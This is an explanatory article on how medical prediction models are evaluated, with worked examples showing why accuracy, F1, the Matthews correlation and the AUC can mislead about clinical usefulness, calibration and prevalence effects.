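# Evaluating medical AI for clinical use: what accuracy and the area under the curve leave out

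## What a medical prediction model puts out and how it is scored

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values or a scan, and returns the probability of a particular health outcome. Some are regression equations with a few inputs, while others are neural networks that process an electrocardiogram or a mammogram directly. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a disease is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that an event will happen later.

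Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles on new models by 2024. Far fewer models reach the market. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, counted 1,357 entries on the US regulator's list of AI-enabled devices in January 2026, some of them successive versions of the same product. In 28% of the entries, the main output was a risk score, an alert or a prediction. Another 57.5% interpret images or signals, and many of those tools also compute a score internally and mark anything that scores above a cut-off.

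Developers tend to sum up a medical prediction model in one figure, either its accuracy or the area under its ROC curve (AUC). Both come from comparing the model's output with what turned out to be true for each patient.

### From a risk to a flag

The raw output is a number between 0 and 1, which software usually displays as a percentage. QRISK3, a tool that British general practitioners use, estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Allix5, which the US medical device regulator authorised in May 2025 (FDA, 2025), turns a screening mammogram into a percentage probability of breast cancer within five years.

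Of 100 people with a correct ten-year risk of 12%, about 12 will fall ill, but the model cannot identify which ones. The committee behind the cholesterol guideline of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, agreed that no tool is very good at separating people who will have a cardiovascular event from people who will not. It still recommended QRISK3, because an estimated risk is useful for deciding whom to treat.

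The decision threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the clinician would act, and it converts the risk into a flag. NICE tells doctors to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to people whose QRISK3 score is 10% or more. Converting the score to a flag loses information, because people at 9.8% and 10.2% have nearly the same predicted risk but only the second is flagged. NICE makes the cutoff less strict by telling doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for it or the score may be too low.

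### Counting the results in 1,000 patients

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have it. It flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and later tests establish who had the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
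| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Sensitivity and specificity both come from the columns of the table.

The rows give the predictive values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 40 of 135, or 30%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who are free of it: 855 of 865, or 98.8%. The NPV is high largely because 95% of all the patients are free of the disease. A flag raises a patient's risk from 5% to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.2%.

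A clinician with a patient in the room knows the model's prediction but not yet the true diagnosis. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, regard the predictive values as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity, which start from the true diagnosis.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV). A test manual may state that 86% of men with prostate cancer test positive, and a reader may wrongly conclude that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 hospital physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Each problem stated the prevalence, sensitivity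 and specificity and asked for the PPV. Wrong answers ranged from 65% on the easiest problem to 93% on the hardest. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not score significantly higher than the students, though specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. The sample is small and the marking was strict (an open answer counted only if it matched the calculated value, allowing for rounding), but the result fits older work they cite, in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast cancer version of the problem.

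Part of the difficulty lies in percentages. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* lists five studies, three of them randomised trials, in which estimates were more accurate when the figures came as natural frequencies, that is, as counts of people like those in the table above. The same sum in percentages needs Bayes' rule:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

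For the 1,000 patients this is 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135, which is 30% again. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives a mammogram example with a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 9% and a prevalence of 1%, which makes the PPV about 9%. Out of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do about 89 of the 990 without it.

Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, while the predictive values change with the population. For example, Hefter and colleagues quote a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The PPV is 2% when 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus and 82% when 1,000 in 10,000 do.

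ADNEX, a real model, shows how the PPV rises when a disease is common. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive operations. Van Calster and colleagues applied it to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 (a sensitivity of 95%) and 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours (a specificity of 64%). The specificity is much worse than the 90% in the invented example, but the PPV is 72% because nearly half of these women had cancer. In a group where only 5% had cancer, the PPV would drop to about 12% if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

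### Moving the threshold

All of these figures belong to one threshold. Suppose the clinicians in the 1,000-patient example tried a stricter line and a looser one.

| Threshold | Flagged, of 50 with the disease | Flagged, of 950 without it | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 19 | 50% | 98% | 57% |
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| 2% | 48 | 380 | 96% | 60% | 11% |

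The model and its predicted risks are the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% finds eight more patients with the disease but adds 285 false alarms. With this model, the only way to raise sensitivity is to accept lower specificity. A sensitivity quoted alone means very little, because any model reaches 100% if it flags everybody.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each threshold gives one point, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity, the share of healthy patients flagged, on the horizontal. The three rows give the points (0.02, 0.50), (0.10, 0.80) and (0.40, 0.96). The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above the highest predicted risk and no one is flagged, to the top right, where the threshold is zero and everyone is flagged. A model that scored patients at random would follow the diagonal.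 The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that the thresholds are hard to see on an ROC plot. Two models can have similar curves even though a 10% threshold falls at quite different points on each. Plotting sensitivity and specificity as two separate lines, with the threshold on the horizontal axis, avoids the problem.

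### Whose patients the model was tested on

Any of these figures can come out too high if developers compute them on the wrong patients. The worst choice is the patients the model learned from. A model trained on many inputs from few patients will pick up chance patterns in the data along with real ones, so it scores very well on those patients and worse on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting.

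Collins and colleagues measured the effect using records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built models to predict death from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) plus ten columns of random noise, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, and scored each model on the same sample used to build it. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples, the same method produced AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average they were clearly too high. The excess disappeared only in very large samples.

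Internal validation estimates how the model would do on new patients from the same population. The most familiar method is to set aside a random portion of the data, often 30%, and test on that. Collins and colleagues advise against it in most cases. Splitting leaves less data to build the model and often too little to test it, and a developer who dislikes the answer can split again. They prefer bootstrapping, which goes as follows:

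1. Build the model on all the data and compute its apparent performance, say an AUC of 0.85.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on this sample, then score the resulting model on the sample and on the original data. The gap between the scores is the optimism.
4. Do this at least 500 times, average the gaps, and subtract the average from the apparent figure. An average gap of 0.04 would bring 0.85 down to 0.81.

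Refitting a large neural network 500 times may not be feasible, in which case they accept a single split of the data, provided both parts are very large.

External validation tests a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. ADNEX's developers built it from data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The 894 women above came later, between 2015 and 2019, and their data were not used to build it. Such tests can show that a model already in use is inaccurate. Collins and colleagues describe one that compared QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, with the older Framingham heart score, which NICE recommended at the time. In that test, Framingham's predicted risks were systematically off.

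They do, however, call it "unhelpful and arguably misleading" to describe a model as validated just because a study was labelled a validation, since performance varies between hospitals, countries and years and no study can establish that a model is always valid. They also criticise journals that refuse any development paper without an external test, because this encourages authors to use whatever second dataset is convenient. If the original data were large and representative and the internal validation was sound, an immediate external test may be unnecessary. Most models do not meet those conditions, and the value of a claim of validation then depends on which patients the model was tested on, and when.

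### Five kinds of performance

Statisticians have proposed dozens of ways to score a prediction. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) sorts 32 of them into five kinds. Each kind measures a different aspect of performance, and the external test of ADNEX provides an example of each.

| Kind of performance | Question | ADNEX in 894 women |
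|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do patients with the condition get higher risks than patients without it? | AUC of 0.91 |
| Calibration | Do the predicted risks match the observed rates? | 23% more cancers than predicted |
| Overall | How close are the risks to the actual outcomes, scored as 0 or 1? | Average squared gap of 0.133 (0 is perfect) |
| Classification | Does the threshold put patients in the right group? | 79% correct at a 10% threshold |
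| Clinical utility | Do the flags lead to better decisions? | Better than extensive surgery for all or for none, at every threshold from 5% to 40% |

Measures of discrimination, calibration and overall performance assess the predicted risks themselves. Measures of classification and clinical utility can be calculated only after someone has chosen a threshold. Accuracy, a classification measure, counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary major operation as one error each, while a measure of clinical utility weights them by how much harm they do.

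The ADNEX column also shows that a single model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Its AUC of 0.91 is high, but the model underestimated the risk of cancer in this population, which the AUC alone does not show. The scheme applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It fits less well when software has to find lesions within an image, because nobody can count the lesion-free places that the software correctly left unmarked.

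A surgeon who reads "12% risk of malignancy" beside a patient's name has four practical questions. Is the risk right, meaning that about 12 of 100 women given this figure would turn out to have cancer? Should the surgeon act on it, given the harm the larger operation does to a woman whose tumour is benign? Does it hold for this patient, who may be younger than most of the women in the study or come from a hospital with different equipment? And how uncertain is the model's prediction for her in particular? The order matters because nobody can weigh benefit against harm using a wrong risk, and a benefit averaged over 894 women may be missing in the patient's own group.

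## What an accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of patients a model classifies correctly at one threshold. For the 1,000 patients above, the model got 40 true positives and 855 true negatives, so its accuracy is 89.5%. Calling all 1,000 patients healthy would require no model and would be right 950 times, for an accuracy of 95%.

### Accuracy depends on how common the disease is

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and prevalence sets the weights:

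accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 5%, sensitivity has one twentieth of the weight in the accuracy figure. Among 1,000 patients, a model with 90% specificity that missed all 50 sick patients would still be 85.5% accurate.

The next table shows results for the same model, still at 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in populations where the disease is more common.

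| | 5% have the disease | 30% have it | 50% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 89.5% | 87% | 85% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| PPV | 30% | 77% | 89% |

From left to right, accuracy falls slightly while the model becomes far more useful. At 5% prevalence it is less accurate than calling everyone healthy, and at 30% it is 17 points more accurate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences generally makes no sense. They add that developers often train medical models on data in which the disease is more common than in the clinic. If the test patients come from the same artificially balanced pool, the developer may get the results in the right-hand column, where nine flags in ten are correct, while a clinic gets those in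 the left-hand column, where three in ten are.

### A missed disease and a false alarm count the same

When the clinicians lowered the threshold from 30% to 10%, the model found 15 more patients with the disease and raised 76 more false alarms. It therefore classified 61 fewer patients correctly, and accuracy fell from 95.6% to 89.5%. Judged by accuracy, the best of the three thresholds is the one at which the model misses half of the patients with the disease.

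Whether the change is a loss depends on what follows a flag. If a flag leads to a blood test and a missed diagnosis leads to a death, 76 extra tests are well worth doing to catch 15 more patients. Acting at a 10% risk implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If clinicians accept that ratio, the weighted errors add up to 244 at the 30% threshold (25 missed cases times nine, plus 19 false alarms), 185 at the 10% threshold and 398 at the 2% threshold. Flagging nobody, the rule that beat the model on accuracy, is the worst of the four at 450, and the 10% threshold is the best.

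Nine is only one possible ratio. An essay on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), argues against any score that builds in such a ratio, because people differ in how they value outcomes and therefore in the risk at which they would act. Researchers who publish a model do not know what its future patients would prefer.

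### Accuracy can reward wrong risks

A performance measure is proper if no set of wrong probabilities can score better on average than the true ones. Accuracy is improper at most of the thresholds that clinicians use.

Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 20% for a disease that doctors should act on when the risk is at least 10%. A model that correctly gives each patient a 20% risk flags all of them. It is right about the 20 who have the disease and wrong about the other 80, so its accuracy is 20%. A second model wrongly gives each patient a 5% risk and flags nobody, so its accuracy is 80%. Acting at 10% implies that one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. The second model's 20 missed cases are therefore as bad as 180 false alarms, compared with 80 for the first model, even though its accuracy is four times as high.

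Accuracy implicitly sets the threshold at a 50% risk, because flagging a patient is more likely to be right than wrong only above that level. When clinicians act at a 10% risk, flagging patients whose true risk is between 10% and 50% lowers a model's accuracy on average, even if the model reports their risk correctly.

Van Calster and colleagues measured the size of the effect in a simulation, where they knew each patient's true risk. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients, about 30% of whom had the disease, and set the threshold at 10%. They scored the true risks and ten distorted versions of them. The true risks had an accuracy of 41%. The version with the highest accuracy, 74%, divided every risk below 50% by ten and raised the rest to at least 95%. At a 10% threshold, that version flags only the patients whose true risk is at least 50%. On net benefit, which weights the two errors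 by the odds of the threshold, the true risks scored 0.231 and that version scored 0.096. The effect also occurs with real patients. The accuracy of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, fell from 79% to 69% when the same researchers corrected its risks.

With the threshold moved to 50%, none of the distorted versions was more accurate than the true risks, although several were equally accurate. So accuracy is a fair measure when a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, which is seldom true in medicine.

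### The usual substitutes

Researchers who know that accuracy misleads when a disease is rare usually turn to one of four other measures, all calculated from the same counts of true and false positives and negatives. The table below gives these measures for the 1,000 patients, at the three thresholds and for the rule that flags nobody. The last column gives the model's results in the population where 30% have the disease.

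| | 30% threshold | 10% threshold | 2% threshold | Flag nobody | 10% threshold, 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 89.5% | 61.8% | 95% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 85% | 78% | 50% | 85% |
| Youden index | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |

All four fix accuracy's most obvious defect, since flagging nobody now gets the lowest score in its row. Van Calster and colleagues still rate them "inadvisable" for models that support clinical decisions. Their main reason is that none is proper at the thresholds clinicians use, meaning that distorted risks can score better than the true ones. In the simulation, the best distorted versions raised balanced accuracy from 0.57 to 0.68, F1 from 0.50 to 0.56 and the Matthews correlation from 0.19 to 0.34. Van Calster and colleagues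 do accept sensitivity and specificity as a description if a paper reports both together, and likewise PPV and NPV.

A more serious problem is that each measure has a built-in assumption about how bad false positives and false negatives are, and the reader cannot see it. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) makes this assumption visible by writing several measures as one formula. The formula weights each cell of the table, then divides the weighted total of the correct cells by the weighted total of all cells. Accuracy weights all four cells equally, and other weights give balanced accuracy or F1.

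### Balanced accuracy and the Youden index

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Youden index is their sum minus one, so both measures always rank models in the same order. Neither changes with prevalence as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The Youden index gives false positives and false negatives equal weight only when half the patients have the disease, as *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed. Youden had written in 1950 that the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable. The index averages over the sick and the healthy separately, so each patient in the smaller group counts for more. At a prevalence of 25%, one missed case weighs as much as three false alarms, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. For the 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 5%, one missed case weighs as much as 19 false alarms. Choosing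 the threshold that maximises the index therefore amounts to acting once a patient's risk reaches the prevalence, whatever the disease or the treatment.

Smits gives the example of an oncologist testing for lung cancer, which was more common in men than in women. The index gives a missed cancer less weight in a man than in a woman, though the oncologist is unlikely to consider it less serious.

He accepts the index in some settings but objects to using it by default. In screening, where the disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a health system wants high sensitivity. Where the disease is common and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, it wants high specificity. The index favors the appropriate measure in both cases. He adds that nobody needs a cut-off early in a test's development.

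Because balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, it is 85% both in the population where 30% of flags are correct and in the one where 77% are. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) points out that balanced accuracy cannot reveal a low PPV, whereas the Matthews correlation reflects it.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the model's yes-or-no flags and the patients' yes-or-no outcomes. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

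MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the true and false positives, TN and FN the true and false negatives.

Its main defenders are Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. They argue that it is high only when a model does well on both the sick and the healthy. One of their invented examples has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. The model flags 90 of the sick and all 9 of the healthy, so it has learned almost nothing. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, while the MCC is −0.03. All six of their examples describe a poor model, and of the three measures only the MCC was low in every one. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, proposed it as the standard measure for yes-or-no classification. The review *TRIAGE* also recommends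 it for data in which one group is much larger than the other, but notes that the formula can be undefined. When the model flags nobody, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman set the value to 0 in that case, as does the table above.

The MCC reveals when a model is lopsided. But in the example with 91 sick patients, the sensitivity of 99% and the specificity of 0% reveal this too, and also show that the model fails on the healthy patients.

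The MCC is weaker as a way of choosing between models. Chicco and Jurman tested five methods of telling colon cancer from healthy tissue using the gene activity of 62 people, 40 of whom had cancer. Accuracy and F1 both favoured a method with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 52%. The MCC favoured another, with 85% and 69%, and they take its side. Applied to all 62 people, those rates mean about 3 missed cancers and 11 false alarms for the first method, against 6 and 7 for the second. The first is better for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than about 1.3 false alarms, which is presumably nearly everyone. (The data are also thin, as each test set held about a dozen people, though they averaged over ten runs.)

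The implied trade-off is also hard to pin down. Ferrer, in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), rearranges the formula into the Youden index multiplied by a second term:

MCC = Youden index × √((sick × healthy) / (flagged × unflagged))

For the 1,000 patients at the 10% threshold, the second term is √((50 × 950) / (135 × 865)), or 0.64, so the MCC is 0.70 × 0.64, or 0.45. At the 30% threshold, where the model flags only 44 people, the second term is 1.06. This is why the MCC is higher at the stricter threshold although the Youden index is not. The weight the MCC gives a missed case relative to a false alarm therefore depends on the number of patients flagged as well as on prevalence, and no clinician sets it. Ferrer prefers expected cost, which has the user state the cost of each type of error.

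### F1, and tasks without true negatives

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which machine learning papers call precision and recall. It simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula omits true negatives, so F1 does not count the many healthy people a model correctly classifies.

Maximising F1 also implies a particular threshold. F1 is twice the number of sick patients flagged, divided by the number flagged plus the number sick. Flagging one more patient with a risk of *s* adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2*s* is larger than the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the predicted risks are correct, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. If 0.53 is the best our model can do, maximising F1 means flagging patients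 whose risk is above about 27%.

The threshold that maximises F1 rises as the model improves, though the harm of a missed case has not changed, and it can never exceed 50%. It also depends on who else is in the dataset. Maximising F1 may mean flagging a patient with a 10% risk if everyone else's risk is lower, but not if everyone else's is 50%. If a model gives every patient the same risk, flagging them all maximises F1. Van Calster and colleagues list F1 among the measures that behave properly when the threshold equals the prevalence, but Lipton and colleagues' result implies that this is not true in general. In the simulation, half the best F1 was about 28%, which happens to be close to the 30% prevalence.

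F1 also changes if one swaps the labels and scores the model on finding healthy patients instead of sick ones. In Chicco and Jurman's example with 91 sick patients, it falls from 0.95 to 0. Lipton and colleagues object to using F1 for sorting tumours into benign and malignant, because both kinds of error are harmful there. Of the 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, F1 is the only one that fails both of the review's tests. It is not proper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities. It also ignores true negatives, and so mixes a description of the model with an unstated judgement about which patients matter.

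That last objection does not hold in lesion detection, where nobody knows the number of true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues do not apply their advice to this task. Accuracy, specificity, balanced accuracy and the MCC all need that number, but F1 does not. If the scans contain 50 lesions and the software makes 60 marks, 40 of them on real lesions, then there are 20 false marks and 10 missed lesions, and F1 is (2 × 40) / (2 × 40 + 20 + 10), or 0.73.

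F1 still gives a missed lesion the same weight as a false mark. F-beta, a more general version, gives a missed lesion β² times the weight of a false mark, so with β = 2 a miss counts four times as much and the score in the example becomes 0.77. The user still has to choose β, but the choice is explicit.

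## What the AUC measures and what it leaves out

Accuracy and its usual substitutes all depend on a threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. To calculate it, compare every patient who has the condition with every patient who does not, and count the pairs in which the first has the higher predicted risk, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (patients with the condition × patients without it)

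The 1,000 patients from the earlier example, 50 sick and 950 healthy, make 47,500 pairs. The three thresholds divide them into four bands.

| Predicted risk | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 25 | 19 |
| 10% to 30% | 15 | 76 |
| 2% to 10% | 8 | 285 |
| Below 2% | 2 | 570 |

Each of the 25 sick patients in the top band ranks above the 931 healthy patients in the lower bands, which gives 23,275 correct pairs. The next two bands add 12,825 and 4,560. In another 5,035 pairs, both patients are in the same band. Counting each of these ties as half a correct pair adds 2,517.5. The total is 43,177.5 out of 47,500 pairs, an AUC of 0.91. Joining the three points of the ROC curve with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the same figure. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

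### Why it became the default

ROC curves come from signal detection theory, and radiologists adopted them before most of medicine did. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* dates their first use in clinical epidemiology to the early 1980s. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 PubMed abstracts. The median publication year of those values was 2018.

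The AUC is appealing largely because a model's developer can report it without choosing a threshold, which may be impossible before anyone knows how clinicians will use the model. The AUC also does not depend on prevalence. The model's PPV was much higher in the population where 30% have the disease, but its AUC is still 0.91, because the numbers of sick and healthy patients cancel out of the formula. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the AUC to compare predictions of several complications, some rarer than others.

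We can expect a model to have the same AUC in two places only if both have similar sick patients and similar healthy patients. A model that relies heavily on age will have a higher AUC among people aged 20 to 90 than among people aged 60 to 65, who differ less in age. A lower AUC at a second hospital may therefore mean only that its patients are more alike.

An AUC of 0.9 means that the model would be right nine times in ten in the kind of psychology experiment where each trial presents two stimuli and exactly one contains the signal. Readers often mistake this for accuracy on individual patients, but in a clinic nobody can guarantee that exactly one of two patients is ill. The closest general link between AUC and accuracy is that, if the curve has no dents and half the patients are sick, accuracy at the best threshold cannot exceed the AUC. In the example, the best balanced accuracy at any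 of the three thresholds is 85%, below the AUC of 0.91.

### Only the order counts

The formula uses the predicted risks only to determine which of two patients has the higher one, so any change that preserves the order leaves the AUC unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every risk from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, by 100, which makes the highest possible risk 1%. The clinicians they consulted would never consider extensive surgery at a risk below 5%, so all 434 women with cancer would get the smaller operation, even though the AUC would still be 0.91.

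The size of the gap between two patients' predicted risks does not affect the AUC either. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* points out that a sick patient given a 19% risk and a healthy one given 17% count the same as a pair given 90% and 20%.

The AUC is a proper measure, but infinitely many wrong sets of risks score as well as the true ones, and Van Calster and colleagues call such measures semi-proper. This limitation can be useful. Recalibration can correct risks that are all too low but can't fix a model that ranks patients badly, and the AUC measures only the ranking. It therefore describes the model as it would be after its risks were corrected, which is a problem only if nobody corrects them. A separate check of calibration is needed to show whether they need correcting.

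### Thresholds that no clinic would use

The AUC is also the average sensitivity over every specificity from 0% to 100%, and most of that range may be irrelevant. In the example, thresholds below 2% flag more than 40% of the healthy patients. The area under that part of the curve is 0.59, out of a total of 0.91, but it is irrelevant to clinicians who act at a 10% risk.

Two models can have the same AUC but suit different purposes. Consider two tests that give only a positive or a negative result. Test A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, while Test B has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The ROC curve of such a test is two straight lines that meet at a point, and the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.80 for both tests.

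| 1,000 patients, 5% with the disease | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 285 | 95 |
| PPV | 14% | 27% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Test A finds ten more cases than Test B but raises 190 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. A is the better test for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better for everyone else. In a population where 30% have the disease, A raises only about 2.3 more false alarms for each extra case, so it becomes the better test for many of the people who preferred B, even though both tests still have an AUC of 0.80.

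The two models' ROC curves cross, and *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a paper on blood tests for a stomach bacterium, warns that the AUC can mislead when this happens. If one curve lay above the other at every point, the model with the higher curve would be the clear choice and would also have the higher AUC.

### An average over populations that nobody chose

Flores and colleagues showed that, for a calibrated model, the AUC equals accuracy averaged over a set of prevalences, and that the model's scores determine which prevalences are in the set.

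Reweighting the patients so that half of them have the condition does not change the AUC. If the scores are calibrated on this balanced group, a share *t* of the patients with a score of *t* are sick and a share 1 − *t* are healthy.

1. Pick a healthy patient, with a score of *t*. The share of sick patients who score higher is the sensitivity at threshold *t* (leaving ties aside). The AUC is therefore the average sensitivity when the scores of healthy patients serve as thresholds.
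2. Now let the scores of all patients serve as thresholds. A patient with score *t* is healthy with probability 1 − *t*, and half of all patients are healthy, so each threshold needs a weight of 2(1 − *t*). The AUC is the average of 2(1 − *t*) × sensitivity.
3. The same argument, starting from a sick patient, makes the AUC the average of 2*t* × specificity.
4. The mean of the two expressions is also the AUC:

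AUC = average of [(1 − *t*) × sensitivity at *t* + *t* × specificity at *t*]

The part in brackets is the formula for accuracy as a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with a prevalence of 1 − *t*. So each patient with a score of 0.8 contributes the model's accuracy in a population where 20% have the condition. (The third version of the paper prints the theorem with a factor of one half in front of the average. That cannot hold, because accuracy is at most 1 and no calibrated model could then have an AUC above 0.5. Each of the two terms in the brackets averages to half the AUC, and together they make the whole.)

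Suppose half the patients in a test set have the disease. One model assigns half of all the patients a risk of 20% and the other half 80%. A second model assigns a quarter of them 10%, half of them 50% and a quarter 90%. Both models are calibrated, and both have an AUC of 0.80. The first model's AUC is an average of its accuracy at prevalences of 20% and 80%, and the second's is an average over prevalences of 10%, 50% and 90%. Neither average includes accuracy in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease.

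Flores and colleagues conclude that comparing models by AUC is unreliable even when the models were trained on the same data. The statistician David Hand had similarly found that the AUC of a calibrated model averages its errors over many ratios of harm between a missed case and a false alarm, and that the model's scores determine those ratios. Flores and colleagues object to this weighting because a patient's risk of syphilis is a poor guide to how much worse untreated late syphilis is than unnecessary penicillin. They propose a score that averages over a range of prevalences set by the user.

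How much this objection matters depends on how the AUC is used. If the AUC is read as the chance of ordering a random pair of patients correctly, the objection does not arise, because two models are compared on exactly the same pairs. It does arise when a higher AUC is treated as evidence of better decisions, as it is in many papers.

### The dispute over rare diseases

Many machine learning researchers hold that the AUC is misleading when a disease is rare, because it does not reflect the low PPV of most models for rare diseases and may barely change when a model improves greatly. In the example, if a better model moved 10 of the 19 healthy patients in the top band down to the next one, the PPV at the 30% threshold would rise from 57% to 74%, but the AUC would rise by only 0.004.

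The usual proposal is to replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The area under it is the AUPRC. Researchers often approximate it by the average precision, which takes the PPV at each threshold and weights it by the sensitivity gained since the previous, stricter threshold. For the 1,000 patients, using the three thresholds and the rule that flags everyone, this is

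0.50 × 57% + 0.30 × 30% + 0.16 × 11% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.39

At 30% prevalence, the same model gets 0.78. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, still argues for the AUPRC and credits the argument to a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 11 teams built software to find early cancer in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The winning team's software had an AUC of 0.920 on a test set in which about 12% of the images showed early cancer or its precursors. With the threshold set to find 90% of these, its PPV was 32%. The organisers then resampled the images to the ratio they expect in practice, 100 normal images to each abnormal one, and the PPV fell to 3.5%, or about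 28 false alarms for every true one. Hospital sepsis alerts have shown the same pattern of a high AUC and few true alerts. Both PPVs imply that the software flagged roughly a quarter of the normal images, so the difference comes almost entirely from the mix of images.

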